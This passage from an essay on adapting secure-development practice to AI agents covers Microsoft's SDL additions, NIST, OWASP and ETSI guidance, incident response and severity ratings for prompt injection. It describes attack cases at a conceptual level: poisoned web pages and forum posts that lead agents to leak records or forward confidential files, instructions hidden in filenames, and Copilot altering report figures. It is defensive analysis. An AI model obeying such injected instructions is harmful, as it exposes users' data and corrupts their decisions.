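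Permissions can also grow through ordinary work. In July guidance on agent identity, Microsoft (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role. The agent's job later expands to repairing the problems it finds, and the team grants more access than the repairs need. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially, and tools that examine an agent's permissions in combination.

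Comparing two model versions takes more tests than many teams might expect. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against the old version and 4% against the new one. A team would need about 1,140 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 129 trials of each, it would expect two or three successes against the old version and about five against the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Running both versions on the same scenarios usually reduces the number of trials needed.

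### Six additions to Microsoft's SDL

Microsoft has required its teams to use the SDL since 2004, according to its advice on security governance, and it began adapting the process to AI years before its February 2026 post. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to the SDL's "bug bar", the scale the company uses to rate flaws. The 2026 post added six areas and promised detailed guidance on each.

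| Area | What the guidance asks a team to do |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map where untrusted data enters, and set limits the system must never cross |
| Observability | Record each run's context, sources, tool calls and permissions |
| Memory protections | Establish the user's intent and the text's source before saving it, then reassess it on retrieval |
| Agent identity and roles | Give each agent its own identity, a named owner and roles sized to its tasks |
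| Model publishing | Create a process for releasing and managing models |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Be able to stop an agent quickly and cancel its credentials |

The first four have their own guidance, and the July guidance on identity covers part of the sixth. It warns that a shutdown has to invalidate the agent's credentials and tokens, and advises teams to rehearse the shutdown. Model publishing has had less attention. The closest counterpart is a white paper with NVIDIA, listed on Microsoft's blog, about the risks of models whose weights anyone can download.

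Microsoft's products do not yet fully meet its own principles for AI memory. Microsoft (2026) wants software outside the model to control access to memories, and wants a record of where each memory came from. Microsoft 365 Copilot logs when a memory changes, so a security team can investigate. But Microsoft describes a complete record, from the source text to its effect on later answers, as a goal.

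### NIST, OWASP and ETSI

Guidance from outside Microsoft varies in how much it prescribes. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A team using it assigns responsibility, describes how people will use the system, measures its risks and decides how to handle them, but largely chooses its own controls. *Architecting Trust*, by Nagdev and Singh, maps the framework onto Microsoft's platform for building agents. This helps that platform's customers but ties a general method to one company's products.

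OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, has a Top 10 for language-model applications that describes common risks and ways to reduce them. A team can check a design against it in an afternoon. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the Copilot flaw of that name, reports that the list's 2025 edition ranked prompt injection first. The list is less helpful for finding an attack path that combines several harmless tools, because it treats each risk separately.

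EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets out security provisions for AI systems from design to disposal, including threat modelling, testing and monitoring. Under the standard, developers should treat a major update as a new model version and test it again. This retesting provision addresses the release problem most directly, but someone still has to decide whether a rewritten tool description is a major update.

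None of these documents specifies an acceptable attack success rate. Microsoft's posts also report no trial showing that teams find more flaws with its new guidance than with the old methods. Chen and colleagues' review of 50 papers includes only two on operations and one threat model, compared with eleven on attacks, twelve on defences and ten benchmarks. The new methods are sensible responses to known attacks, but nobody has measured their advantage over a careful conventional review.

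### Responding to an incident

Responders to a conventional incident can replay the input, find the defect and prove that the patch works. Microsoft writes in a post on incident response for AI that the basic practices still apply, such as putting one person in charge and containing the harm before finishing the investigation. It splits the repair into three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known inputs or restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related cases and widens the protection. The third stage, making lasting changes to classifiers, models or the surrounding system, takes longer.

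If the software company finds a customer's record in a forum reply, it can delete the reply, stop the assistant from posting and revoke the assistant's tokens. Microsoft's target is for a team to be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes, before anyone knows the root cause. The team would then look for every session that read the stranger's post and check the memories, files and scheduled tasks those sessions created.

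That search depends on the logs. Microsoft's guidance on observability gives the example of a research agent that passes a poisoned web page to an email agent, which forwards confidential documents. Response times and error rates stay normal. Investigators need to know which text entered each context window, where it came from and which permissions applied. Microsoft suggests that a system may not be ready for release if nobody can reconstruct a run from its logs.

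Detailed logs conflict with data minimisation because they hold private facts that a task never needed, such as a customer's operation. Microsoft advises companies to settle this before an incident. One compromise would be to keep sources, labels and tool names for months, but the full text for only a few weeks. Investigators would then know that an old session had read an outside email, but not what the email contained.

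Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each repair, since a single successful test proves little. A company can use its incident rate to set the length of this period. If it had been detecting two incidents a month and the repair did nothing, it would still detect none in the next month about 14% of the time (e^−2), and none in the next six weeks 5% of the time. This assumes that incidents occur independently and that attackers keep trying at the same rate, but they might pause and return with a new attack.

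### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

A model fails when it follows instructions injected by an outsider, but Microsoft doesn't classify every such failure as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI in August of that year. Under its current published criteria, an injection is rated critical if it steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user clicking anything. If a click is required, the rating is important, one level lower. Extracting a system prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability.

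These ratings leave room for judgement. SearchLeak required a click, but the Cloud Security Alliance notes that Microsoft rated it critical. The ratings also affect bounty rewards. In a bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, Microsoft paid only for flaws rated critical or important that researchers could reproduce on the latest version. The maximum listed reward was $8,000 for manipulating a model's response, compared with $30,000 for code injection. Under the rules, injections that affected only the attacker, and flaws in insecure agents that users built themselves, might earn nothing.

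Reproducing an injection can take many attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time, an investigator who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95^20). A fair rule would set a minimum number of attempts before the investigator can reject a report.

Researchers have objected to some of Microsoft's decisions. TecnetOne reports that Microsoft rejected four Copilot reports by the engineer John Russell because they didn't meet its criteria. Russell replied that rival assistants blocked the same inputs, which shows that a defence was possible, but not that an attacker could gain anything from the inputs. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reported that a file's name could carry instructions to the coding assistant. The vendor answered that its "Workspace Trust" feature, which asks users whether they trust a project's folder, should prevent the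 problem. But a developer who trusts the project's code may not have considered that its file names could act as instructions.

Judging an injection by its consequences is reasonable, since a security team can't treat every odd answer as an emergency. Microsoft's published criteria work less well for false content. Måløy's attack changes figures in a report, which could lead a company to a bad decision even if the attacker receives nothing. Microsoft opened cases for his vulnerability reports, but its criteria describe data theft and privileged actions much more precisely than corrupted documents.

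Microsoft's older severity criteria for Windows offer a better way to rate such flaws. They give a flaw a higher rating if an attacker can do more damage by combining it with behaviour that works as designed. Under the same rule, an injection that seems only to change an AI assistant's answer would be rated by what it could then make the assistant do with its ordinary tools.

### Repairs on the provider's servers

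When a provider fixes a hosted assistant, all its customers get the fix automatically, but they can't test it first or return to the old version if it disrupts their work. They may also struggle to tell what changed. According to UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, the SearchLeak patch closed the reported path but left the underlying architecture unchanged.

Responsibility can also be unclear when the assistant and its model come from different companies. In its Copilot bounty terms, Microsoft directs researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Yet one of Microsoft's fixes for Måløy's attack on Copilot was to upgrade to a newer OpenAI model.

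An altered document, like a poisoned memory, remains after the repair. A report that Copilot altered in April would still contain the hidden instructions, and a colleague could pass it to another AI product that has no defence against them. When Måløy published in late July, he knew of no complete remedy for customers and advised them to review outside documents before giving them to Copilot. Customers can also run a small set of harmless tests against the live service every week, which may reveal changes the provider didn't announce.

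### Failed models or misplaced boundaries

In its February post, Microsoft claims that "AI dissolves the discrete trust zones assumed by traditional SDL". Its later guidance is more moderate. In its post on observability, it says that adapting the SDL "doesn't mean reinventing the wheel", and in its post on incidents, it keeps most existing practices. Shostack + Associates, a firm that teaches threat modelling, also presents AI threats and controls as building on existing ideas. The firm was advertising a course on the subject, but the case of the office assistant supports its view.

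The first diagram puts the whole assistant inside the employee's trust zone. A reviewer using it to examine the forum leak would see a post coming in, a record coming from an internal database and a reply going out through a valid staff account. Nothing on it would prompt her to ask whether the post had selected the record. On the redrawn diagram, the tool call comes from an untrusted component, so the 2006 method requires her to ask who authorised it. The two reviews differ only in where the boundary is drawn. However, this comparison favours the old method, because whoever redrew the diagram already knew about the attack.

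Chen and colleagues argue that agents break four assumptions of conventional security. The first two are that a team can specify acceptable behaviour in advance and that it can verify that behaviour before release. Both fail for the model but still hold for much of the surrounding code, as the test with a replacement program shows. Another is that failures are exceptional. The SDL never fully relied on that assumption, because it includes a servicing stage to handle vulnerabilities that teams miss. For the same reason, Microsoft overstates the difference when it writes that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can eliminate risks completely.

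The last assumption, that authority passes stably from one party to another, had already failed for Hardy's compiler. Agents make the problem much harder because a model reinterprets the user's request at every step. Chen and colleagues call the result a failure of "trust decomposition", meaning that designers connected an unpredictable planner to powerful tools without adequate checks between them. This diagnosis supports the view that designers put the boundaries in the wrong place, since they could have separated the planner from the tools.

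The old method helps least with validation. A database field for a date can reject anything that isn't a date, but an email to an assistant can legitimately contain almost any sentence, including an instruction. No rule about the email's form can separate safe text from hostile text before it enters the context window. A designer can move the check to the tool call, where the arguments have a fixed format and the recipient is known, but that check misses answers to the employee, which involve no tool call.
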